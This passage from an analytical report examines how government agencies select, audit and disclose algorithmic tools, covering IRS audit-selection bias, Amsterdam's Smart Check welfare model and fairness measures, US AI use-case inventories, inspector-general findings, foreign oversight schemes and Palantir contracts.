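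Cutting EITC audits reduces the number of people affected but does not make the selection among EITC claimants fairer. If the IRS had cut its 2014 EITC audits by 53% and chosen returns in the same way, the ratio of Black taxpayers' audit rate to other taxpayers' would have fallen from 2.9 to about 2.2, by the study's lower estimate. Among EITC claimants, the ratio would still have been 2.9. The division also started almost as many audits in total as before, because its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. The net effect depends partly on who received those other audits.

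The IRS also introduced a new scoring model for selecting audits in 2024 and filled in many missing parental records with help from the Social Security Administration, although fathers' records still have large gaps. It designed two machine-learning pilots. One would be tested against the existing program at finding ineligible credit claims. The other looks for false business expenses on returns that claim credits, a target closer to the one Elzayn and colleagues recommend.

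TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goal for reducing the racial disparity in audits and had not decided how it would use the results. IRS officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk, but TIGTA found it unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race. Elzayn and colleagues had already measured this using random audits and estimated race probabilities. They found that the IRS audited Black EITC claimants more often than others at every level of underreported tax, so the old selection method did not meet the standard the officials described.

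The IRS has agreed to TIGTA's and GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open after the agency's January 2025 updates. These include excluding people who did not reply when calculating audit results, and checking the program for bias. Some of the program's risk scores dated from 2001. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS research unit that estimates taxpayers' race has since lost 63 employees who worked on AI, which could slow this work.

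### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to prevent bias before its model affected anyone. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding problems in a higher share of those it investigated. Its Smart Check model scored each application, and those scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model using code and test results that the city provided.

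The city took many precautions. It chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it reached its results, and the model's 15 features did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool, lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights. One employee was to check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another was to investigate it and a third was to decide. Staff also received training and written instructions intended to prevent automation bias.

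The labels were weaker. They came from past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had some discretion in deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy". More than half the training cases had that label, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A model trained on such a mixture will score ordinary applicants too high. If 7% of applications deserved investigation and the training cases were otherwise typical, an application with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation.

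### Four ways to measure fairness

Amsterdam had to choose a measure of fairness when it compared the model's mistakes across groups. Lighthouse Reports gives figures for the original model under four measures. "Sound" here means that human reviewers saw no need to investigate.

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
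| False discovery rate | What share of the flagged applications are sound? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group has a sound application that the model flags? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of the sound applications does the model flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. The results differ because the two groups have different base rates. The figures imply that reviewers considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

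In a smaller example, groups A and B each have 1,000 claims, with 200 wrong in A and 100 wrong in B. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Sound claims flagged | 80 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 33% | 53% |

People with sound claims are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, but a flag is much less reliable in group B. To lower B's false discovery rate to 33% while still catching 80 wrong claims, the agency would have to cut B's false flags from 90 to 40. B's false positive rate would then be 4.4%, and people with sound claims would be more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

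In general, if *p* is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FDR the false discovery rate and TPR the share of wrong claims that the tool catches,

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR.

If *p* differs between two groups, an imperfect tool that catches some wrong claims cannot have the same false positive rate, false discovery rate and true positive rate in both. But a more accurate tool can narrow one gap without widening another. If the tool in the example flagged 1% of sound claims instead of 10%, the false discovery rates would be about 5% and 10%, and the false positive rates would still be equal. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

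Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This is a reasonable aim, but it does not give people with sound applications an equal chance of avoiding investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applications from each group in the city's data, it would have flagged about 35% of the sound non-Dutch applications and 26% of the sound Dutch ones.

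### The reweighting and the live pilot

Before launch, the city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

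The city then reweighted the training data so that some cases counted more than others. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the statistical link between nationality and the label, so features that stand in for nationality became less useful for predicting the label. The city needed applicants' nationality to do this, even though the model never used it as a feature.

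On the same applications, the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city corrected only for nationality, so it left the differences between men and women as they were.

In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, although the city had wanted it to fall, and investigators were about as likely to find a problem as before. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the model.

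Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which is consistent with the unusually high share of investigation-worthy cases in the training data. The city could have raised it. The reversal in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed since the test, or the reweighting may have fit the old applications too closely. Some of the difference may also be chance, since the pilot lasted only about three months. The cause is harder to find because the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran its analysis for the journalists.

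Amsterdam's safeguards did work in one respect, because the city measured Smart Check's live results and stopped using it. But the city has not fully updated its public register. The entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but even after an update in September 2025, the listed advantages still include assessing applications better than staff do and treating most groups more equally.

### Rotterdam and France

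Rotterdam used a risk model to score welfare recipients and investigated those with the highest scores. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) states that the model's racial and gender biases fell disproportionately on migrant mothers in deprived areas. The paper dates the end of the model to 2023, after Lighthouse Reports exposed these biases, although the city seems to have stopped using the scores in 2021. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

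van Schie and colleagues argue that the city could have identified the biases beforehand by examining the model's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. That would probably have caught the more obvious problems in Rotterdam, where the scores depended partly on gender and language skills. Amsterdam's experience suggests that it is not enough. Its model had no such features and was still biased, in a direction that changed between the test and the live pilot.

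France's national social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it too had never audited its welfare fraud model for bias. Without an audit, an agency has no basis for saying that its model is fair. Outsiders cannot easily check either, since in earlier investigations the journalists fought for more than a year to obtain the materials needed to do so. Amsterdam found more bias than either of these agencies reported because only Amsterdam tested for it.

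### Whether human or random selection does better

Agencies can reply that the alternatives to a model also produce mistakes. Amsterdam had evidence that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and people with only Dutch nationality than people with another nationality. Bias in a model is therefore not in itself a reason to return to human selection.

Amsterdam's original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The reweighted version looked fairer than the caseworkers in the test. In the pilot, it led to more investigations but did not find problems much more often. The city could no longer compare the model's bias with that of the caseworkers, because the model had completely replaced their screening. If the city had left a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two over the same months.

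Random selection would give every group of EITC claimants the same audit rate on average, but it would find fewer errors than selection by a model. The random audits found that between 19% and 34% of EITC claimants, depending on race, had wrongly used head of household, a filing status with lower taxes for unmarried people who support a dependant. Among the returns chosen by the simulated credit model, the figure was 62%.

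That does not justify the racial gap, because the IRS could have chosen a different model. About 90% of the returns either simulated model selected had some underreported tax, and the model that targeted total underreported tax found more money while selecting fewer Black claimants. But under that model, the IRS would have audited other claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants and largely stopped looking for wrongly claimed children. The government may have good reasons to keep checking those claims, since about a quarter of EITC spending is improper. However, Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax, so doing so is a policy choice the agency should be able to defend.

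An agency that relies on a model should still investigate some cases at random. Random investigations burden the people selected, most of whom may have done nothing wrong, but the sample can be small. Only about 2% of the IRS's audits for 2014 were random. Without them, the researchers could not have tested what auditors would find if the model had a different target.

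## What official audits and public inventories find

Official reviews of US agencies' AI mostly check whether an agency has listed and documented its tools, and rarely whether the tools' outputs are correct. Researchers testing the IRS's audit selection and staff testing Amsterdam's Smart Check compared each tool's choices with what investigators later found. Federal auditors more often start from agencies' annual use-case inventories.

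### What the 2025 inventory counts

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. They classed 445 of them, or 12%, as high-impact, the category to which OMB's minimum practices apply. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these, nearly half. Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new category for those that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency has determined are not.

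Agencies disclosed 3,611 AI uses for 2025. GovExec reports this as a 105% increase since 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports an increase of nearly 70%. The percentages differ because GovExec used OMB's first count for 2024, which was 1,757. Agencies later submitted more uses, bringing the final 2024 total to 2,133, and 3,611 is 69% more than 2,133.

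Neither figure measures how much agencies' use of AI has grown. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to report research projects, and it told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, the total grew by about half. Roughly 9% of the entries are for tools that agencies have retired, and most of the rest are still in development or on trial. However, OMB lets agencies report some everyday uses, including drafting documents and summarising long reports, collectively unless they are high-impact. A chatbot that officials use to summarise case files might therefore have no entry of its own.

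The share of high-impact uses fell from roughly 16% in 2024 (when OMB called them rights-impacting or safety-impacting) to 12% in 2025, though their number rose from around 340 to 445. NASA also affects this share, because only one of its entries is high-impact. Without NASA's entries, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

For each deployed high-impact use, an agency must answer nine questions about risk. Seven are multiple-choice, including questions about whether the agency tested the tool before deployment and whether people can appeal. OMB does not ask for the tool's error rate, how often officials overrule it or how many appeals succeed. An agency could truthfully answer that it had tested a tool even if the tests showed that the tool was wrong in a third of cases.

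### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information; had paused or ended any use that fell short |
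| Veterans Affairs | Answered all nine questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Had not finished its monitoring plan or an independent review for its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records-management system as not high-impact; had not met all requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
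| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk categories; had ended no uses for noncompliance |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Published no updated inventory and did not reply to FedScoop |

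Some of the agencies in the last row may have complied without publishing anything. Homeland Security had also been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But Justice classes 36% of its AI uses as high-impact and Homeland Security 23%, so the lack of published information from these two agencies leaves a large gap in the public record. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database.

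Reclassifying a tool can be a reasonable correction. The two uses that Energy reclassified, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, are versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant that staff can use without making decisions about the public. But the new label exempted both tools from the practices just as the deadline arrived. Energy did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

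Few agencies used waivers. One was the Department of Energy, whose chief AI officer waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. However, the department classifies this tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

The contrast with the 110 determinations is unsurprising, because OMB's memo makes a determination easier to file than a waiver. Many of the 110 tools may have little effect on anyone, so these counts do not prove that agencies used determinations to avoid the rules. To find out whether they did, an auditor would have to examine how officials use each tool.

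### Two high-impact uses at the health department

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 447 AI uses, more than any other agency, and classed two as high-impact. Veterans Affairs gave that label to 59% of its uses. Some difference is expected because Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals, while HHS mostly funds, regulates and studies health care. But HHS also has custody of migrant children who arrive without a parent, and an error in their records can do serious harm.

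One of the two high-impact tools would verify the identity of adults who apply to care for such a child. The other, iVeri-Fi, checks identities for the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that HHS lists both as not yet deployed, although according to its own entry for iVeri-Fi, a contractor began using the tool in 2024. The nine risk questions apply only to deployed high-impact uses, so HHS did not have to answer them for any of its 447 entries.

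In 2024 HHS placed four tools in the older rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories. None of them is listed as high-impact in 2025. The most sensitive is ACF Horizons, which the refugee resettlement office uses with the data company Palantir to process records on children separated from their parents. The settlement in *Ms. L. v. ICE* requires border officials to send the office certain information about the parent. This information arrives as free text, sometimes with required details missing, and the office used to track it "manually and inconsistently". The tool extracts the details and checks whether any are missing, so that staff can ask for them.

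HHS accepts that OMB presumes this use to be high-impact, but argues that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any significant decision. That description is fair if staff read the original notice before they act. The danger is that an error leads staff not to act. If the tool wrongly records a parent's details as present, nobody asks border officials for them, and there is no decision for an official to review or a family to appeal. The tool may still make fewer mistakes than the manual tracking did. HHS could compare the two, but OMB's inventory form has no field for the result.

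The refugee office also has a backlog of forms reporting concerns about the safety of children it has released. In 2024, HHS described an AI tool that would recommend which forms staff should handle first. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool under another name, though it may not be the same one, and mentions only extracting data and checking completeness. A child whose form ranked low might have waited longer for help, so the lower classification is easier to defend if HHS dropped the ranking.

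HHS has a weaker case for no longer listing a scholarship tool even as presumed high-impact. It plans to have generative AI read essays from applicants for health-service and nursing scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". A first score can easily determine which applicants the reviewers take seriously, and OMB's definition of high-impact AI covers access to education.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that HHS's published justifications are only two sentences long, too short for an outsider to judge. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, sees the test itself as the problem. She told FedScoop that whether AI is a principal basis for a decision "can be really hard to tell", while it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision process. Her test would be harder to evade, but it would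 also cover many minor tools, so OMB would probably have to set lighter safeguards for those.

### GAO's audit of the IRS inventory

GAO spent almost two years examining the IRS's AI uses and published its findings in March 2026. The auditors compared inventories from 2022 to 2025 and checked the June 2025 internal inventory for empty fields and inconsistent dates. They also read other documents and interviewed the officials responsible to find tools missing from that inventory. They then compared their findings with federal law, OMB's guidance and the IRS's own policies.

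The IRS's internal inventory had 126 active uses, up from 10 in August 2022. Some of this growth came from late reporting, since 43 uses had begun before August 2022 but entered the inventory in 2023 or later. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research, so the public could see fewer than half. Tax compliance and fraud were the focus of 43 uses, 18 of which were in operation.

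GAO found at least one problem in 62 of the 126 entries. More than a quarter of the 126 did not state how the tool was supposed to benefit the agency, which makes it difficult to judge later whether the tool works. Nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. An agency needs to know which tools are in operation to determine which ones must already meet OMB's requirements.

One inventory entry combined three uses of the same AI. The IRS had built it to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later began using it to choose whom to audit for noncompliance. IRS officials said one entry was enough because the uses had similar goals. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS would consider the risks of each use and decide whether it was high-impact. GAO has the better argument, because a model that works well on one group of taxpayers can do badly on another.

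The IRS had also left out of the inventory several AI tools that its Criminal Investigation unit had from contractors. The tools gather information online to help build criminal cases. The officials responsible told GAO that they knew about the IRS's AI rules but not that the rules applied to contracted tools. They also worried about revealing investigative methods to people outside law enforcement. They planned to submit seven more uses, and GAO suggested that the IRS list such tools in general terms and keep a more detailed inventory separately.

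The IRS's AI inventory may be missing more tools. About 80% of the uses it lists involve a contractor, but the agency had not searched thousands of existing contract documents for AI. It had bought software that can search the full text of contracts, and had listed that software in the inventory, but did not plan to use it for this search.

Staff cuts weakened the IRS's checks on AI. Besides the losses in its research unit, the team that oversees AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its staff. In early 2025 the team suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries and began to accept entries with little more than a tool's name, a contact and a business unit. In March 2025 the IRS also suspended central reviews of AI uses. It restored expert review for high-impact uses in February 2026 and has agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations.

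IRS officials also told GAO that with fewer enforcement staff, the agency will conduct fewer audits and may not have enough results to retrain its models. Having too few results would also make it harder to tell whether the models still choose the right returns to audit. GAO did not test whether they do, because its own audit covered the inventory and the management of AI investments.

### Missing test records

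TIGTA, the inspector general for the IRS, looked more closely at individual tools in its September 2026 report, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*. Of the five AI uses it gave as examples, one had documents describing how the IRS had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documentation, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

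Managers in the research unit told TIGTA that they had checked whether the data suited each use, but had not made documenting or standardising the checks a priority. That may be true, but auditors, courts and data scientists who later change the model cannot use checks that were not documented. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is. TIGTA warned that without written procedures, the IRS may get inaccurate or biased outputs. The IRS replied that it had already adopted TIGTA's recommendations on data quality.

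TIGTA also recommended that the IRS follow OMB's requirements for high-impact AI. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026. OMB's deadline for those assessments had passed in April, but in its reply the IRS treats them as work to finish while the tools stay in use.

Inspectors general at other departments have also concentrated on governance. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) describes a review in which the inspector general praised Homeland Security for appointing a chief AI officer and listing its AI uses, but identified 20 areas for improvement. The trade outlet MeriTalk reports that auditors at the Department of Agriculture found officials had put adopting AI ahead of security controls. Such findings can prevent data leaks and neglected duties, but a claimant cannot use them to determine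 whether a particular score was correct.

### Checking the outputs

An earlier TIGTA audit, *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), dealt more directly with the models' outputs. It recommended that the IRS use the results of completed tax audits to monitor and refine the models that choose returns. The idea is sound, but the IRS counts unanswered letters as errors, so its random tax audits would be a safer standard for judging the models.

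In *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, Bramwell (2026) reports that TIGTA found the IRS's data on its chatbots too unreliable to show whether they work well. According to GAO, the IRS's chatbots and voice bots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season. These bots serve taxpayers rather than officials, but an agency with similarly poor data on a decision-support tool would also be unable to tell whether it works well.

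Directly checking a tool that extracts facts from documents takes fairly little work. For example, an auditor could draw 300 of HHS's family-separation notices at random. Two people would read each notice without seeing the tool's output, agree on the correct details and compare them with what the tool recorded. At ten minutes per reading, this would take 100 hours.

Even if the tool got all 300 notices right, its true error rate could be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* notices is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, that chance is about 5%, so the auditor could be reasonably confident that the tool errs in fewer than 1% of notices. In general, a sample without errors supports an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate. For a sample of 30, the limit is about 10%, which is far too loose for records on separated children.

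The sample has to include notices that the tool marked as complete, since the most harmful mistakes would be among them. Scores that predict future events are harder to check, because the auditor needs to know what happened later.

### Audits and disclosure in the Netherlands, Britain and Canada

In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit assessed each algorithm against a framework covering governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT security. Six of the nine did not meet all the basic requirements. The police, for example, did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. Two other organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what.

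These auditors chose the algorithms and examined each one, so they could find problems an agency would not report about itself. Nine algorithms are too few to show how common such problems are across the Dutch government. Many of the requirements concern the agency's control over its algorithm, so an algorithm can pass even if no one has measured its error rate.

In 2024, the Dutch Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations and counted 433 AI systems. The organisations had listed only about 5% of them in the country's public register.

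Britain relies on disclosure under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which public bodies publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. This covers more than OMB's high-impact category, because a tool can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. The record also has a field for the model's performance, which OMB's inventory lacks, although the public body supplies the figures itself. The government made the standard mandatory for its departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted in 2025 that public bodies had published only 33 records by January of that year.

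In Canada, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated decision system, and must publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score determines an impact level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter duties. The system can decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

Canada's scheme therefore gives the public more to examine than a yes-or-no answer about testing, and it ties the answers to specific safeguards. But the score is based on what the department reports about its own system. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk gets a 15% deduction from its impact score, which can move a system from Level III to Level II. At Level II, a human no longer has to make the final decision, so a department can avoid that requirement by describing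 its safeguards well enough, before anyone has measured whether they work.

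## Data-integration vendors: contracts, access and secrecy

Auditors can usually examine a vendor's tool only as far as the agency can, and the agency's access depends largely on its contract. Palantir, an American company that started in military and intelligence work, supplies data-integration platforms to several civilian agencies. Contracts and other released records show fairly clearly which data these platforms join and what the government pays for them, but contain much less information about how often the results are wrong.

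### Criminal investigations at the IRS

The IRS's Criminal Investigation division has used Palantir's Lead and Case Analytics platform since 2018 and has paid more than $130 million for it, according to contract records that the watchdog group American Oversight obtained and The Intercept described in *Palantir Is Helping Trump's IRS Conduct "Massive-Scale" Data Mining*. The platform combines tax returns, Affordable Care Act data, bank transactions and the data the Treasury's financial crimes unit has collected. Investigators can map calls, texts and emails between people, and use IP addresses to find new suspects and connections.

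A connection such as a shared IP address needs as much checking as a match in a property database, because the two people may be business partners or may use the same library. The Intercept's account covers the data and functions the IRS bought, but not how often the links are wrong or how many leads end in a prosecution.

The IRS may not know what becomes of its leads. According to an IRS document quoted in 404 Media's *Here is the Contract for Palantir’s Super API for the IRS*, the division has no central system for tracking them. Agents keep case files in folders on their own computers, on shared drives and in locked cabinets. Palantir is working on a replacement that would bring these systems together, which could make oversight easier by letting an auditor follow a lead from the first link to the outcome of the case.

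The company is also building an interface meant to make IRS data "easily accessible to any app". This would let the IRS log access in one place, but it would also let an incorrect record reach more programs at once.

### The pilot to select tax audits

The IRS uses a second Palantir product, the Selection and Analytic Platform. In a privacy assessment, the IRS (2023) described it as a search tool for staff looking for refund fraud that other systems had missed, and said it used no machine learning. FindLaw, relying on reporting by Wired, describes the platform as an AI tool being piloted to find the highest-value cases for audits. If both descriptions are right, the platform's purpose and method have since changed, and the 2023 assessment does not reliably describe the pilot.

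"Highest-value" could mean several things. Suppose one audit would probably recover $40,000 and take 100 hours, while another would probably recover $5,000 and take five. The first recovers more in total, but the second recovers $1,000 an hour against $400. The IRS will pursue complicated returns if it ranks audits by total recovery, but may prefer simple ones if it ranks them by recovery per hour. Elzayn and colleagues found that the choice of prediction target largely determined whom the IRS audited, so someone auditing the tool would need the exact definition of "highest-value."

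In *You Do Not Hate The IRS Enough*, Klippenstein expects the software to make it possible for the IRS to audit millions of middle-income taxpayers. He quotes the phrases "near real-time data analysis" and "minimal human contact" from IRS documents. His prediction is plausible if the IRS ranks cases by the amount recovered per hour, but those phrases don't show which taxpayers the pilot selects.

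### Food-aid fraud

The US Department of Agriculture has hired Palantir to look for fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps poor households buy groceries. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), which pieced together the contracts from federal spending data, the department set up a $300 million purchasing agreement with Palantir and then placed separate orders under it. A $250,000 pilot for fraud identification and case handling ran from 6 April to 18 June 2026. Four days later, the department began a one-year order worth about $28 million for the Starlight Platform.

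The second order is more than a hundred times the size of the pilot. The department may have evaluated the pilot while it was running, but it has published no results, and EPIC has asked for any studies or audits. The connection between the pilot and Starlight is also uncertain, because the spending record describes Starlight in a single phrase.

The department's justification for limiting competition mentions automated alerts to detect "threats or anomalies". The definition of an anomaly matters because about 42 million people used the programme in 2025. If the department ran a tool on all of them and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would flag 42,000 people by mistake. The department can't do that yet because only 29 states have handed over their recipients' data. The Justice Department is suing states that refused. The states' files include Social Security numbers, which make it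 much less likely that records will be wrongly matched than if only names were used. But a correctly matched record can still look unusual for innocent reasons, such as a move between two relatives' homes. EPIC argues that disclosing how the system works would also make appeals fairer for people accused on the basis of its results.

### Grants and job descriptions at the health department

HHS uses two Palantir tools to find grants and position descriptions that conflict with President Trump's executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* reports that the department's 2025 inventory lists both as deployed by its Administration for Children and Families. The stated benefit is faster review with less work for staff. More than 15 inventory entries list Palantir as a vendor, and most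 belong to that agency, which also runs the reclassified tool for separated children's records.

HHS classed neither tool as high-impact, so it did not have to answer OMB's questions about testing or appeals. The public therefore doesn't know how many grants the tools flagged, what happened to them or how many flags were mistaken. A search for "diverse", for example, could return a grant that promises children a diverse diet. HHS also gave the location of a privacy impact assessment for only one entry in its inventory.

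A lawsuit over a different review shows why the criteria matter and how people can judge them without seeing source code. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used AI to help choose grants to terminate. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the search terms included "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay", and a federal court found that the government had used protected characteristics to identify grants.

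### Four kinds of opacity

An agency may be unable to explain a vendor's output for four different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Obstacle | Example | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrecy | The vendor knows how its tool weighs a match but won't disclose it | Confidential access to the criteria, the features and the origins of the data |
| Missing contract rights | The vendor keeps logs that the agency never bought the right to see | Logs in a readable format, documentation and a right to test the live system |
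| Continual changes | Engineers alter an alert after it has flagged someone | A dated history of changes, and the version and data in use on the day of the flag |
| Unexplained models | A language model ranks an application low for reasons nobody can fully trace | The exact model version and settings, and many test cases with known answers |

A vendor has a legitimate interest in hiding its methods from competitors. Auditors can often protect that interest by reading the material in confidence and publishing only their conclusions, but this does little to help a claimant contest a particular flag. Much of what a data-integration platform does depends on how the agency has set it up, such as which registers it joins and what score triggers an alert. The vendor can disclose those settings without revealing the trade secrets in its general software.

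An agency can most easily add missing contract rights before it signs. Once staff depend on a platform, the vendor can charge more for access or refuse it, and the agency can't credibly threaten to leave.

Continual changes are harder to deal with because they are often improvements. According to the contract records, Palantir engineers and IRS staff continuously update the investigators' platform together, which probably helps them fix faults quickly. But if the software linked two people in March under a rule that the engineers replaced in June, running the case again in July won't reproduce the link. The auditor needs both the old rule and the old data, since a corrected address could hide the original mistake.

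Even a vendor that cooperates fully may be unable to explain a large language model's output. An official can ask the model for its reasons, but those may not match what produced the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. It judges an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, and finds that models' explanations of themselves do help.

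An auditor can apply the same idea to a single case. If the model's explanation for an applicant's low ranking is a lack of supervisory experience, the auditor can add such experience to a copy of the application and run the model on it. If the ranking doesn't change, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

### Testing without source code

When an agency can't see inside a tool, M-25-21 lets it either query the tool directly or send the vendor test data instead. Both methods work best with cases whose correct answers the agency already knows.

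Suppose an agency wants to know how often a platform confuses people like the two Maria Novaks. It assembles 250 pairs of records that belong to the same person but contain a typing error or an old surname, and 250 pairs that belong to different people with the same name and birth year. The vendor receives all 500 pairs without being told which ones match. If the platform links 235 of the matching pairs and 10 of the others, it misses 6% of the true matches and wrongly links 4% of the pairs that belong to different people. If 5,000 of the agency's 100,000 claimants share a name and birth year with a different person who owns property, the agency could then expect about 200 wrong links.

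Direct queries are better for finding out what influences a score. The tester submits two copies of a case that differ in one respect, such as the claimant's postcode, and compares the scores. With enough pairs, the tester can estimate how much the postcode affects the score, even if the vendor never reveals the formula.

But changing one feature at a time can miss rules that combine features. If a tool flags only people who both rent and have moved twice in a year, changing just one of those facts in a settled homeowner's file has no effect. Testers can try combinations, but 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million. Tests can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 random test cases.

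An agency that sends test data to a vendor has to trust that the vendor used the same version and settings as the live system. The vendor could also adjust the tool to do well on those cases. The agency can reduce both risks by holding back some cases and submitting them later through an ordinary official's account.

Neither method shows whether the live registers contain mistakes, since the agency has usually cleaned its test records. The results also no longer apply once the vendor changes the tool. Source code would not solve these problems, because it does not contain the registers and may not contain the agency's own settings. Access to the live system and its change history would probably be more useful than source code for most audits of a data-integration platform.

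### OMB's purchasing terms

OMB's purchasing memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), tells agencies to obtain this kind of access in their contracts. The law firm Wiley summarises it in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025). The memo applies to contracts that agencies award or renew after 1 October 2025, except for AI in national security systems. Its main terms for oversight are:

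- agencies should be able to test a system before they award the contract, and keep the right to test and monitor it afterwards;
- contracts should guard against lock-in, where leaving a vendor becomes too costly;
- vendors may collect and keep government information only when the contract reasonably requires it;
- vendors may not use non-public agency data, or the outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

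The limit on training also gives test data some protection, since a model trained on the test cases will score misleadingly well on them. But the limit may not stop a vendor from adjusting the agency's own system to pass the tests.

Memo M-25-22 mixes requirements with recommendations, and its effect depends on what each contracting officer writes into the contract. The Department of Agriculture placed its food-aid orders after the memo took effect, so the memo should apply to them if the software counts as AI. The contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they include testing rights.

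### The General Services Administration's AI clause

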